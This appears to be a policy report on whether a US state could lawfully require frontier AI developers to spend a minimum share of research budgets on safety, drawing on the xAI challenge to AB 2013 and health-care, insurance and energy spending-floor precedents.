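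xAI sued three days earlier, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three claims:

- The law takes property without compensation, because details of training data are trade secrets and lose their value once competitors know them.
- It compels speech. xAI argued that California wanted to expose supposedly biased data and so influence what its models say.
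- It is too vague, because terms such as "dataset" and "data point" have no definition.

In January, xAI (2026) asked the court to block enforcement during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, quotes his reasoning on speech at length in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare models before they choose one. He found nothing in the text suggesting that California was trying to control the models' outputs. The language about bias that xAI had quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

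Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win. Evidence might later show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

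He was less sympathetic to the vagueness claim. He reasoned that the twelve topics made clear what a summary had to contain, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint, which suggested it understood the term. He left open whether the law treats data used for "training" differently from data used for "development".

The property claim failed at this stage too, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Sokhansanj had pointed out in January, in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing, so xAI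 would probably have to show why its own summary would reveal more.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit later in March. California told the court in July that AB 2013 regulates "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported, and no decision was known in early December. A win for California would let it keep enforcing AB 2013 while the lawsuit continued, but would not finally settle whether the law is valid.

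### What could a state make a developer report?

The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is more relevant to a safety-share report than AB 2013 is, because it concerns figures about a company's operations. The Ninth Circuit decided the case on November 9, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the judges separated three kinds of report.

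The judges let California require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these disclosures were commercial speech and accurate figures would help investors. They applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and held that it was probably unconstitutional. They reached the same result for the requirement to report climate-related financial risks, which made companies give subjective predictions on a politically contested subject.

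| What a state might require | Closest part of *Sanchez* | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's research spending and safety share | Emissions from its own operations | Probably valid |
| How its suppliers divide their own research budgets | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Probably invalid |
| Whether its safety spending is adequate, and how far it lowers catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports | Probably invalid |
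| Its safety findings and code | None | Doubtful |

The share of spending that a developer devotes to safety research is a fact about its own business. Investors could use it to judge legal and financial risks, and customers could use it to compare developers. A developer could object that the label "safety research" is contested, so reporting the figure would force it to endorse the state's opinion. California could reply that the figure follows a statutory definition, and let the developer add that it would define safety differently.

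A warning label would be riskier. A federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico from making manufacturers label products that contain certain long-lasting chemicals, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are generally more cautious about disclosures that imply a product is harmful. A state should therefore ask for the safety share in a yearly report rather than require a notice beside every chatbot.

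The example floor's itemised account would go to the Attorney General, not the public. That protects trade secrets but weakens the argument that the account helps consumers choose. Confidentiality also does not entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities confidentially report their major donors, because it could discourage people from giving. The state's better defence is that it needs the account to enforce a valid spending rule, much as it needs payroll records to enforce a minimum wage.

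The *Sanchez* ruling could also be overturned. One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, would have blocked even the reports on companies' own emissions, because he did not think usefulness to investors was enough to make information commercial speech. His dissent could interest the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If his view prevailed, a rule requiring developers to publish their safety share would be much harder to defend.

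A duty to publish research findings, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would already face serious free speech problems. A scientific paper expresses its writers' conclusions and does not propose a sale, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. The state could compare its rule with the federal duty to post the results of many clinical trials, but that comparison would better support a duty to publish test results for a model on sale than a duty to publish every finding of a research team. A confidential audit would also detect relabelling, and it would compel much less speech.

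*Sanchez* offers some support for the spending floor itself. The judges said California could have regulated emissions directly, and that this would have restricted speech less than requiring climate-risk reports. A spending floor would likewise directly regulate what a company does.

### Paying for other people's research

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make someone pay for another person's speech. The main cases concern compulsory fees for food advertising:

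- In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers* (1997), the Supreme Court let the government charge California fruit growers for general advertisements. The fee was part of a wider programme that already regulated how they sold their fruit.
- In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), it struck down a similar fee on mushroom producers, because the programme did little except pay for advertising.
- In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), it upheld a fee on cattle sales that funded beef advertisements. Federal officials controlled the message, so the advertisements were the government's own speech.

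These cases hardly affect the example floor, because the developer pays its own researchers and decides what they publish. It could also choose to fund a university laboratory, but the state would not be compelling it to support the laboratory's views.

The objection would be much stronger if the state collected the money. If it took $700 million from a developer and gave it to independent researchers who published papers calling for a halt to frontier AI, the developer could say the state had forced it to finance a campaign against its own business. The state could rely on *Glickman* if the levy belonged to a wider safety programme and paid mainly for technical work. It could rely on *Johanns* only if officials controlled the message, and researchers under that control would lose much of their independence. Paying for the research from general taxes would avoid most of this dispute, since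 taxpayers have no general right to withhold money from programmes they dislike.

### Is "safety research" too vague?

Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands and to limit arbitrary enforcement. The amendment relies on a project's "main purpose", which can be hard to identify. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends $850 million on work that plainly qualifies and another $200 million on making models follow instructions more reliably. The second project could prevent a model from escaping control, but it could also make the product more useful. The developer's safety share is 10.5% if that project counts as safety research, but only 8.5% if it doesn't, which would violate the law.

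Vagueness about what counts as safety research is a real difficulty, though it would probably not invalidate the whole floor. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic rules may be less precise than others, partly because businesses can plan ahead and ask officials for clarification. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when a law carries civil rather than criminal penalties. Many projects would clearly count as safety research, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen.

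California could strengthen its position by listing examples and letting an agency rule on doubtful projects in advance. It could also excuse a developer that had classified a project reasonably and in good faith. Without these protections, a developer penalised over the $200 million project would have a good chance of defeating that particular penalty. If a court decided the floor regulated speech, it would demand a clearer definition from the start.

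### Would a floor take a developer's property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the same rule binds the states. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. To decide whether it does, courts usually apply *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and consider the regulation's economic impact, whether it upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action.

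The example floor would probably pass. The developer keeps the $700 million in its own business, chooses the projects and owns the results. Even if its total budget stayed the same, it could spend $9 billion on capability research. Many laws require companies to spend money, and an industry that several states already regulate cannot reasonably expect to avoid new duties.

This could change if a floor applied retroactively. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled for a company that had left the coal business decades before Congress ordered it to fund health care for retired miners. Five justices thought that a general duty to pay money was not a taking. One of them, Anthony Kennedy, still cast the deciding vote for the company because he thought the law reached so far into the past that it violated due process. A floor should therefore cover only future budgets.

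Trade secrets are the more vulnerable property. Sokhansanj explains that a claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI, whereas developers would have fair warning of a floor's reporting duties if they were announced in advance. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and a floor could allow the same redactions in spending reports. But a duty to publish code would destroy much of the secrecy that gives the code its value.

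### Does the floor single out a few companies?

Only a handful of developers would cross the floor's thresholds, so they could complain that the state had singled them out. Courts rarely accept that complaint against an economic rule. The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. The floor names no developer, applies to any company that crosses the thresholds, and imposes a duty instead of a punishment.

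The free speech objection would be stronger if courts treated AI developers like publishers. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so that only a few newspapers paid anything. The Court feared that a state could use such a tax to punish its critics. California could reply that the floor's thresholds are based on computing power and ability to pay, neither of which depends on the content of a model's output. That reply would be less convincing if legislators had promoted the floor as a way to punish one company for the viewpoints in its chatbot's answers.

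## How have earlier state minimum-spending laws fared?

States and cities have already set minimums for how much private companies spend on health care and how much renewable energy they sell. A federal appeals court struck down Maryland's minimum for spending on employees' health care because it conflicted with a federal statute on employee benefits. Another upheld San Francisco's under the same statute, and a third upheld Colorado's renewable-energy quota under the dormant Commerce Clause. Rhode Island has set a minimum for health insurers' spending on family doctors since 2010, and the main difficulty has been deciding which spending counts. A minimum for AI safety research would raise many of the same problems.

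### Maryland's law for one company

In January 2006, Maryland passed the Fair Share Health Care Fund Act, which covered employers with at least 10,000 workers in the state. They had to spend at least 8% of their Maryland wages on health care or pay the state the difference. An employer that paid $400 million in wages and spent 7% of that, or $28 million, on health care would have had to spend another $4 million on health care or pay it to the state. If it did neither, it faced a $250,000 penalty.

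Judge Paul Niemeyer explained in the Fourth Circuit's *Retail Industry Leaders Association v. Fielder* (2007) that only four employers were large enough for the law to cover. As a nonprofit, Johns Hopkins University had a lower minimum of 6%, which it already met. Giant Food, a supermarket chain, spent more than 8% and lobbied for the law. Legislators spared Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor with many well-paid engineers, by letting employers leave out pay above the state's median household income. That left Walmart, which spent about 7% to 8%.

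A retailers' association sued under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). ERISA does not require employers to offer health benefits, but those that do must follow its rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Required Healthcare Contributions, Fair Share Legislation, and RILA v. Fielder*. Congress displaced "any and all State laws" that "relate to" employee benefit plans so that companies could run one plan for the whole country.

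Maryland argued that its law did not regulate benefit plans, because Walmart could leave its plan alone and pay the state instead. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that better benefits would help Walmart recruit and keep workers, while paying the state would gain it nothing. It concluded that raising benefits was "the only rational choice", so the law in effect dictated the plan. The majority added that Walmart did not divide its health spending by state, and that similar laws in other states would make it track a different minimum in each.

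Judge Michael, who dissented, thought companies had a real choice. The law did not favor either option, and a company that wanted to keep a uniform national plan could pay to do so.

The retailers also claimed that Maryland had violated the Equal Protection Clause by singling out Walmart. The trial judge disagreed, finding that the law's categories were not irrational, and the appeals court did not need to decide the point. If a law written with one company in mind could pass that test, the example floor's general thresholds should too.

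### Why San Francisco's law survived

San Francisco adopted its own minimum in July 2006. Businesses with 20 to 99 workers had to spend $1.17 on health care for each hour an employee worked, and those with 100 or more had to spend $1.76. For a full-time employee of a large business, that came to about $3,660 a year. Employers could buy insurance, pay into health savings accounts, run a clinic or reimburse medical bills. They could also pay the city, which then offered their workers either cheap or free membership of a public health programme or an account to cover medical costs.

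A federal trial judge ruled that ERISA displaced the ordinance, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him in *Golden Gate Restaurant Ass'n v. City and County of SF* (2008). Judge William Fletcher wrote that employers could realistically pay the city instead of changing their benefit plans, because the payment bought health care for the employees concerned. By May 2008, 734 employers had chosen to pay the city on behalf of 12,900 workers, though the judges said they did not rely on that figure.

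The judges also stressed that San Francisco looked only at how much an employer spent, not at the benefits it provided. They contrasted this with a Hawaii law the same court had struck down in 1980, which required employers to offer a health plan that covered certain benefits, including treatment for alcohol and drug abuse. Congress later amended ERISA to let Hawaii keep its law.

Eight Ninth Circuit judges wanted the court to rehear the San Francisco case. Writing for them in *Golden Gate Restaur, et al v. City and County SF, et al* (2009), Judge Milan Smith said employers in both places had the same choice between changing their benefit plan and paying the government. In his view, it made no difference what the government did with the money. He also noted that a federal court in New York had struck down a similar law in Suffolk County. The Supreme Court asked for the federal government's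 views and then declined to hear the case, according to Certpool, so the disagreement remains.

The 734 employers are good evidence that employers in San Francisco had a real choice. Smith's objection still partly stands, because an employer had to compare its plan's spending with the city's minimum before it knew what it owed.

### Would AI developers have the same defence?

Both cases depended on ERISA, and no federal statute gives AI developers comparable protection. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but its preemption clause covers state laws in only three listed areas, not every state law that relates to AI research.

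If Congress copied ERISA's wording, the example floor would be harder to defend than Maryland's law, because the floor offers no alternative to spending the money. California could add one by letting the hypothetical developer pay its $700 million shortfall into a public research fund. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, this option would not help if the developer gained nothing from the payment, since it would always prefer to hire its own safety researchers. A fund that tested contributors' models for them would be closer to San Francisco's approach. California is also in the Ninth Circuit, where federal judges must follow the San Francisco decision.

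Calling the payment a tax might not help either. Federal courts usually cannot block a state tax, and Maryland cited that rule to try to end the retailers' lawsuit. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument because the law's purpose was to change what Walmart spent, not to raise revenue. Walmart had said it would increase its benefits, in which case the state would have collected nothing. A state that mainly wanted developers to do more safety research would have the same problem.

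### Rhode Island's floor for primary care

The closest working example is in Rhode Island, which requires health insurers to devote a minimum share of their medical spending to primary care.

Rhode Island has two legal advantages in regulating insurers that it would not have in regulating AI developers. ERISA expressly preserves state regulation of insurance companies, which is why Rhode Island could set a spending floor for insurers even though Maryland could not set one for employers. Congress also left insurance regulation largely to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, so the dormant Commerce Clause rarely limits it. Even so, Rhode Island's floor applies only to plans in which an insurer bears the cost of care, not to those that large employers fund themselves.

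From 2010 to 2014, insurers had to raise the share of their medical spending that went to primary care by one percentage point a year. The minimum then settled at 10.7%, which implies a starting share of about 5.7%. Insurers had to show that the increases did not add to premiums, and the state did not want them to meet the requirement merely by adjusting their fee schedules.

By 2025, the state's insurance regulator had decided that its way of counting was out of date. The changes, which it explained in the Rhode Island Office of the Health Insurance Commissioner's *Concise Explanatory Statement*, affected almost every part of the calculation:

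| | Earlier rule | Rule from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share | 10.7% | 10%, to be reached by 2028 |
| Stricter minimum within it | 9.7% on "direct" primary care | 8% through payments for services or fixed payments per patient |
| What counts as primary care | Types of provider and broad categories of treatment, plus "indirect" support | Listed billing codes, plus specified other payments |
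| Total it is measured against | Payments to Rhode Island providers | Payments to providers in any state |
| Insurers covered | Those with at least 10,000 members | Those with at least 5,000 members |

Under the new definition, insurers were starting from about 6.4% (Rhode Island Office of the Health Insurance Commissioner, 2025), far below the 10.7% they were supposed to reach under the old one.

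Suppose an insurer pays $1 billion a year to providers in Rhode Island, including $107 million for what the old rule counts as primary care. Its primary care share is 10.7%. If it also pays $200 million to providers in other states, including those payments in the total reduces the share to 8.9%. If the new billing codes then exclude $30 million that used to count as primary care, the share falls to 6.4%, even though the insurer's payments have not changed.

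The low starting figure therefore does not prove that insurers had been cheating, but it suggests that a company can technically meet a spending floor while spending much less on the intended purpose than the stated percentage implies. An AI developer could relabel capability work as safety research, or remove it from the total used to calculate the percentage, for example by reclassifying some model training as product engineering.

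### Who decides what counts?

An AI regulator would probably face disputes like those over Rhode Island's new definition. A doctor writing for a medical group wanted a payment to count only if it went to a primary care practice, for a primary care service, at a primary care site. Another group warned that some clinicians who work mainly as specialists carry primary care codes. A third asked the state to add community health workers. Several wanted a way to update the list between formal rule changes, and the regulator agreed to review the codes every year and invite public comment.

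A state could use a similar combined test for AI. It might count a project only if its subject was on a list of recognised safety topics and its main purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk. This test would exclude some useful work, such as safety research done by a product team as part of a larger project. The doctor accepted a similar loss, arguing that it might be better to count slightly too little than too much.

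Rhode Island had a great advantage, however, because almost every medical bill already carries codes for the treatment and the type of provider. AI research has no such codes, so a state would have to invent categories and persuade researchers to record their time and computing power under them, or rely on each developer's judgement.

Other states define primary care spending differently. A Massachusetts Senate bill, in a June 2026 version posted by the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2026), would exclude drugs, even those that medical staff administer. Nearly 20 states have initiatives on primary care spending, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *States Lead Efforts to Increase Primary Care Spending*, but there is no national consensus on how to measure it. If states cannot agree on a definition of primary care, they are unlikely to agree on their own on one for AI safety, and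 different definitions could make several research floors expensive.

### Did the primary care floor work?

The results are disappointing so far. The Rhode Island Office of the Health Insurance Commissioner (2026) reported that primary care spending had stagnated through 2024 and that commercial insurers remained far below the 10% they must reach by 2028.

That stagnation happened under the old rule, since the new one took effect only in March 2025. One plausible explanation is that a fixed floor gives companies no legal reason to spend a larger share once they comply, as insurers had when they reached 10.7% on the old definition. The floor's effect on overall medical costs is also hard to isolate, because Rhode Island introduced it alongside limits on how fast hospital prices could rise.

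Cory King, the state's insurance commissioner, told Providence Business News' *Insurers face new rules to bolster primary care* that commercial insurers would not be increasing their investment if his office had not required it. He has an interest in defending his rule, but insurers' slow progress even under a legal minimum makes his claim believable.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Rhode Island has a primary care problem*, the new mandate should add about $40 million over four years, or $10 million a year across all the insurers it covers. The example floor would require one developer to spend 70 times that much each year, so the developer would have a much stronger reason than the insurers to fight it in court or reclassify its spending.

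A 2015 Oregon law required insurers to report how much they spent on primary care, which let legislators see what insurers were spending before choosing a minimum. A 2017 law then required insurers to spend at least 12% of their medical spending on primary care by 2023. An insurer below 12% had to plan to raise its share by at least one percentage point a year.

Under the same approach, the hypothetical AI developer would take seven years to get from 3% to 10%. If its research budget stayed at $10 billion, it would add $100 million to its safety spending each year instead of $700 million at once. That would give it time to hire people and design worthwhile projects, although seven years is a very long time in AI.

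### Minimum loss ratios

Many states also set a minimum loss ratio for health insurers, which requires them to spend at least a certain share of premiums on medical care rather than administration or profit. In the 1990s, New Jersey began making insurers refund any shortfall to customers. Congress adopted the idea nationally in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, setting the minimum at 80% for plans sold to individuals and small employers and 85% for plans sold to large employers. In simplified terms, an insurer that collects $1 billion from individuals and spends $780 million on their care owes them $20 million.

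Congress made this a federal minimum, so states may require more, and New York requires 82% for individuals and small employers. The federal and state laws use the same unit, as minimum-wage laws do, so it is easy to tell which is stricter. Federal and state minimums for safety spending would be as easy to compare only if both laws defined safety research the same way.

Loss ratios also provide the clearest evidence that companies reclassify spending to meet a minimum. In 2010, before the federal rule took effect, US Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that the insurer WellPoint had reclassified more than $500 million of administrative expenses as medical expenses. The federal rule also lets insurers count spending on improving the quality of care. Officials tightened that category in 2022 because some insurers had included overheads such as office space and marketing.

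An AI developer could do the same by charging part of its rent, electricity and executives' salaries to its safety team. Some of these costs are real, since safety researchers need offices, so a state could not exclude them all. It could instead cap overheads at a fixed percentage of a project's direct costs, as many research funders do.

The refund is harder to apply to AI developers. When an insurer spends too little on its customers' care, it makes sense to compensate them because they paid the premiums. Most of the people whom safety research protects are not the developer's customers, and nobody can identify them in advance.

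### Renewable quotas and the interstate grid

Colorado's renewable-energy quota is a useful test of how courts view a minimum share that affects business in other states. Voters required electricity companies to get a set share of the power they sell to Coloradans from renewable sources. The share was 20% when a challenge to the quota reached the federal appeals court. *Tenth Circuit Rejects Commerce Clause Challenge to Colorado's RPS* (Thaler, 2015) gives the figure as 30%, which the largest utilities had to reach by 2020.

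The Energy and Environment Legal Institute, whose members included a coal producer, argued that Colorado was controlling commerce beyond its borders. Justia's *Energy & Environment Legal v. Epel* (2015) explains that Colorado's consumers get their power from a grid that serves eleven states and parts of Canada and Mexico. Colorado's quota would therefore reduce business for some coal producers outside Colorado.

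A unanimous court upheld the quota in July 2015. Neil Gorsuch wrote the opinion, and he took the same narrow view of extraterritoriality eight years later in the Supreme Court's pork case. He found that Colorado did not control prices, tie its prices to those in other states or discriminate against outside generators, according to Mondaq's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Colorado's Renewable Portfolio Standard*. The institute asked the Supreme Court to take the case, claiming that appeals courts disagreed about whether the ban on extraterritorial laws applied only to rules on prices, but the Court declined.

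The reasoning helps the case for a minimum on research spending, which also does not control prices or discriminate. But the institute had appealed only on extraterritoriality, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. Epel*. The ruling therefore does not decide whether a quota could fail Pike balancing. It also does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois.

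Colorado's 20% quota is closest to a sales rule, because it applies only to electricity sold to people in the state. A power company could meet the quota in Colorado and sell only coal power in Wyoming. An AI developer could not separate its markets this way, so a court might consider the burden on the developer heavier.

Renewable energy is also much easier to measure than safety research. A meter records a wind farm's output, and the farm receives a tradable certificate for each megawatt-hour. Companies cannot relabel coal power as wind power without someone falsifying a record. The quota also requires the result the state wants, cleaner electricity, whereas a research floor requires spending that may or may not make AI safer.

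### California's research charge

California has also raised money for research without requiring companies to do any themselves. Customers of its three largest investor-owned electricity companies pay the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) through their bills. It raises more than $130 million a year for research into cleaner and more reliable energy. The California Energy Commission awards most of the money to universities, companies and laboratories, and the utilities spend the rest. Southern California Edison, one of the three utilities, challenged the charge, but a state appeals court upheld it in 2014.

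A similar charge on AI developers would largely solve the relabelling problem, because state officials would choose most of the projects. The state would also decide whether to publish the results. But it would need staff who could judge frontier AI research, and outside researchers might not have access to the models they most needed to study. Developers could object that the state was making them pay for other people's speech.

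Another difference is that a utility with a local monopoly can pass the charge on to customers, who have few other places to buy electricity, while an AI developer that raised its prices could lose customers to a rival outside the law's reach. The example floor also requires an extra $700 million from one developer, which is more than five times what EPIC raises in a year.

### Accounts that a regulator can check

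Insurers and utilities were easier to regulate because they already filed detailed accounts with a state agency. Insurers use standard national forms, and utilities follow a uniform system that specifies where each type of cost belongs. Their regulators can inspect the books and in many cases can refuse price increases. Rhode Island's regulator also has a database of medical claims and plans periodic examinations to check that insurers comply with the new spending floor.

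AI developers file no comparable accounts, and most do not need a state licence to train or sell a model. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute went to safety depended on its own best-effort labels. Financial auditors could confirm that a developer had spent $1 billion on salaries, chips and data, but they could not use existing accounting rules to determine how much of that was safety research.

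Even with these advantages, Rhode Island took about 15 years to adopt a definition it considers precise enough to audit. A state starting with AI developers would have to create the categories, forms and expertise at the same time. It would be sensible to test them by requiring developers to report their spending for a year or two, as Oregon did with primary care, before penalising anyone for spending too little.

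## Which forms of state floor could survive, and how would they be enforced?

A direct floor on research done within the state has the best chance of surviving in court. A duty to publish the safety share is almost as likely to survive under present law and costs developers much less, but the FRONTIER Act would probably displace it. Other designs could direct more money to safety research, but they face stronger objections or depend on a developer's consent. To enforce a floor, a state would need a far larger penalty than the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53.

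| Design | Extra safety spending by the hypothetical developer | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on research done in the state | $100 million a year, if $4 billion of its research is there | The state may be counting work done elsewhere |
| Floor as a condition of sale | $700 million a year | It governs research in other states |
| Duty to publish the safety share | None | Compelled speech now; preemption if the FRONTIER Act passes |
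| Choice between meeting the floor and paying into a research fund | $700 million a year, directly or through the fund | In California, the payment is probably a tax that needs a two-thirds vote |
| Condition on contracts, tax credits or data-centre subsidies | Depends on what the state offers | A condition that reaches beyond the deal is regulation |
| Commitment to an attorney general | Whatever the company accepts | The attorney general needs some existing legal hold on the company |

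### Local research and local sales

A state that sets a floor on local research must define which research is local. Counting only salaries would be simplest, since employers already report wages to the state where each person works. But if the developer paid $1.5 billion in research salaries in California, it would have to spend only $150 million on safety, half of what it already spends. To require more, California would also have to count computing power, including chips in other states, which is the part of the rule most open to challenge.

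A condition of sale avoids this sorting because it covers the whole research budget. But developers could object that the state is regulating laboratories outside its borders, and in Illinois they could cite the Seventh Circuit's ruling against Indiana's e-cigarette rules.

### Publishing the share

A publication duty could require a developer to publish three figures a year: its spending on AI research, the part that went to safety research, and the resulting percentage. The Ninth Circuit's recent climate ruling suggests that a state may require companies to disclose facts like these about their own operations.

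The FRONTIER Act would probably displace this duty but not a duty to spend. A state that enacted both, in separate sections, would therefore probably keep at least one whether or not the bill passed.

### Meeting the floor or paying into a fund

A state could instead let the developer pay its $700 million shortfall into a public fund for safety research. This would help a company that cannot find enough worthwhile projects of its own, but in California it raises a question about votes.

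The California Constitution's *Article XIII A* requires two-thirds of all members of each house to approve any change in state law that makes a taxpayer pay a higher tax. That means 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. A tax is "any levy, charge, or exaction of any kind imposed by the State", with five exceptions, and the state has to prove that a charge is not a tax.

A plain spending floor should need only a simple majority, because the developer keeps the money. In *Schmeer v. County of Los Angeles* (2013), a state appeals court held that a compulsory 10-cent charge for paper bags was not a tax under the equivalent rule for local governments, because shops kept the money.

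The fund is harder to defend. Its best precedent is the California Court of Appeal's decision in *California Chamber of Commerce v. State Air Resources Board* (2017), on the state's auctions of greenhouse gas permits. The legislature had passed the underlying law by a simple majority, and business groups called the auctions an unlawful tax. The court disagreed, reasoning that a tax is compulsory and gives the payer nothing of specific value, whereas companies chose to buy permits instead of cutting emissions and could resell them.

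Paying into the fund would also be a choice, but the developer would get nothing it could use or resell. The state could imitate the permits by letting developers trade surplus safety spending. Under a 10% floor, if one company with a $10 billion research budget spent 13% on safety and another spent 7%, the first could sell its $300 million surplus to the second, and the state would receive no money that could be called a tax.

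The ruling may not help a new law much. CalChamber's *Future of Cap and Trade Requires 2/3 Vote Approval* notes that the judges split two to one and applied the rules in force when the legislature acted in 2006. Voters adopted a stricter definition of a tax in 2010. CalChamber has a stake in this, since it sponsored the 2010 measure and lost the permit case, but it is probably right that the newer definition governs later laws.

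Three of the exceptions might seem to cover the fund:

- A charge for a specific benefit is not a tax, but it may not exceed what the benefit costs the state. If the fund tested a developer's models for $20 million, that would justify a $20 million charge.
- A charge for inspections and audits is not a tax either. It could pay for enforcing the floor, but not for research.
- A penalty for breaking the law is exempt. California could therefore make the 10% compulsory, fine developers that fell short and spend the fines on research, though developers would then no longer have a lawful alternative to meeting the floor.

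A two-thirds vote is possible because Democrats won three-quarters of the seats in both houses in 2024, though some of them might oppose a new tax. Supporters could also go to the voters, who can approve a citizen-proposed state tax by a simple majority, according to Ballotpedia's *California Two Thirds Legislative Vote and Voter Approval*. Even if the tax passed, developers could object to paying for other people's speech.

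### When the state is the customer

The dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict a state when it buys or sells as a private business would. Under this market participant exception, the Supreme Court let South Dakota reserve cement from its own plant for residents, and let Boston require that city residents make up half the workforce on building projects it paid for.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of the exception in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984). Alaska was selling about 49 million board-feet of state timber, and its contract required the buyer to partly process the logs in Alaska before shipping them out. South-Central, which sold whole logs to Japan and had no mill in Alaska, sued. Four justices concluded that Alaska participated in the timber market but was using its position there to regulate the processing market. They wrote that a state may not impose conditions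 with "a substantial regulatory effect outside of that particular market".

Suppose California buys a $50 million chatbot service for its agencies. It could require the supplier to spend 10% of the price, or $5 million, on safety research into the model it supplies. That condition is closely tied to the purchase, unlike a requirement to spend 10% of the company's entire research budget on safety. The four justices similarly argued that if any contract condition were acceptable, a city could demand local workers on every project of any employer it did business with.

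Their opinion did not win a majority, but lower courts have generally followed it. Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, called the distinction between participating in a market and regulating it artificial. He pointed out that Alaska could have reached the same result by selling only to companies with mills in the state, or by subsidising the mills. A company-wide condition that fell outside the exception could still be lawful. Courts would then test it like any other state law, and it would treat local and outside suppliers alike.

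Contract conditions are also relatively safe from Congress, because the FRONTIER Act exempts a state's own purchases. Their weakness is that a developer would rather lose a $50 million contract than spend $700 million to keep it.

Data-centre subsidies offer more leverage. A state with a 6% sales tax gives up $600 million when it exempts $10 billion worth of chips, and it could offer that exemption only to developers with a 10% safety share. A developer could instead build in one of the many other states that offer similar exemptions. The market participant exception would not protect the condition, because the Supreme Court held in *New Energy v. Limbach* (1988) that a state acts as a government when it grants tax relief. The state would therefore have to offer the exemption on equal terms to local and outside companies.

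### A credit for increasing safety research

A tax credit would pay developers to do more safety research without penalising those that declined. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a federal credit equal to 25% of qualifying spending across eight areas, from security to bias and data privacy. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and keep a public safety policy up to date. The credit would expire after ten years. The group wanted Congress to include it in that year's budget package, according to Axios (2025). Congress did not adopt it.

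As the proposal is written, the 25% credit seems to apply to all qualifying spending once the total has gone up, so it would subsidise existing work as well as new research, although Haykel says the rule on rising spending prevents this. If the hypothetical developer raised its safety spending from $300 million to $301 million, it could claim about $75 million for $1 million of new research. If it raised spending straight to $1 billion, it would receive $250 million that year and nothing the next year unless it increased spending again. The developer would do better to raise spending slightly every year.

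A state could fix this by applying the credit only to spending above, say, the average of the previous three years. A developer that had been spending $300 million a year and raised that to $1 billion would then receive $175 million in the first year, a quarter of the increase.

The state should also set a condition on the safety share. If the developer's research budget doubled to $20 billion while its safety spending rose from $300 million to $330 million, it would qualify under the federal proposal even though its safety share had fallen from 3% to 1.65%.

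A credit is worth little to a company that owes little tax. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive a refund or sell their credits, but a refund would cost the state money immediately. The state might also want to limit the credit to local research, as California does with its research credit. The law on such limits is unsettled. In 2004, a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio credit for investment within the state, but in 2006 the Supreme Court dismissed the challenge because the taxpayers had no right to sue.

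### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

A state attorney general can sometimes get a company to agree to commitments that no statute requires. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan under charity law, and both demanded commitments before agreeing not to oppose it.

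The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) deals mainly with who makes safety decisions:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider investors' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
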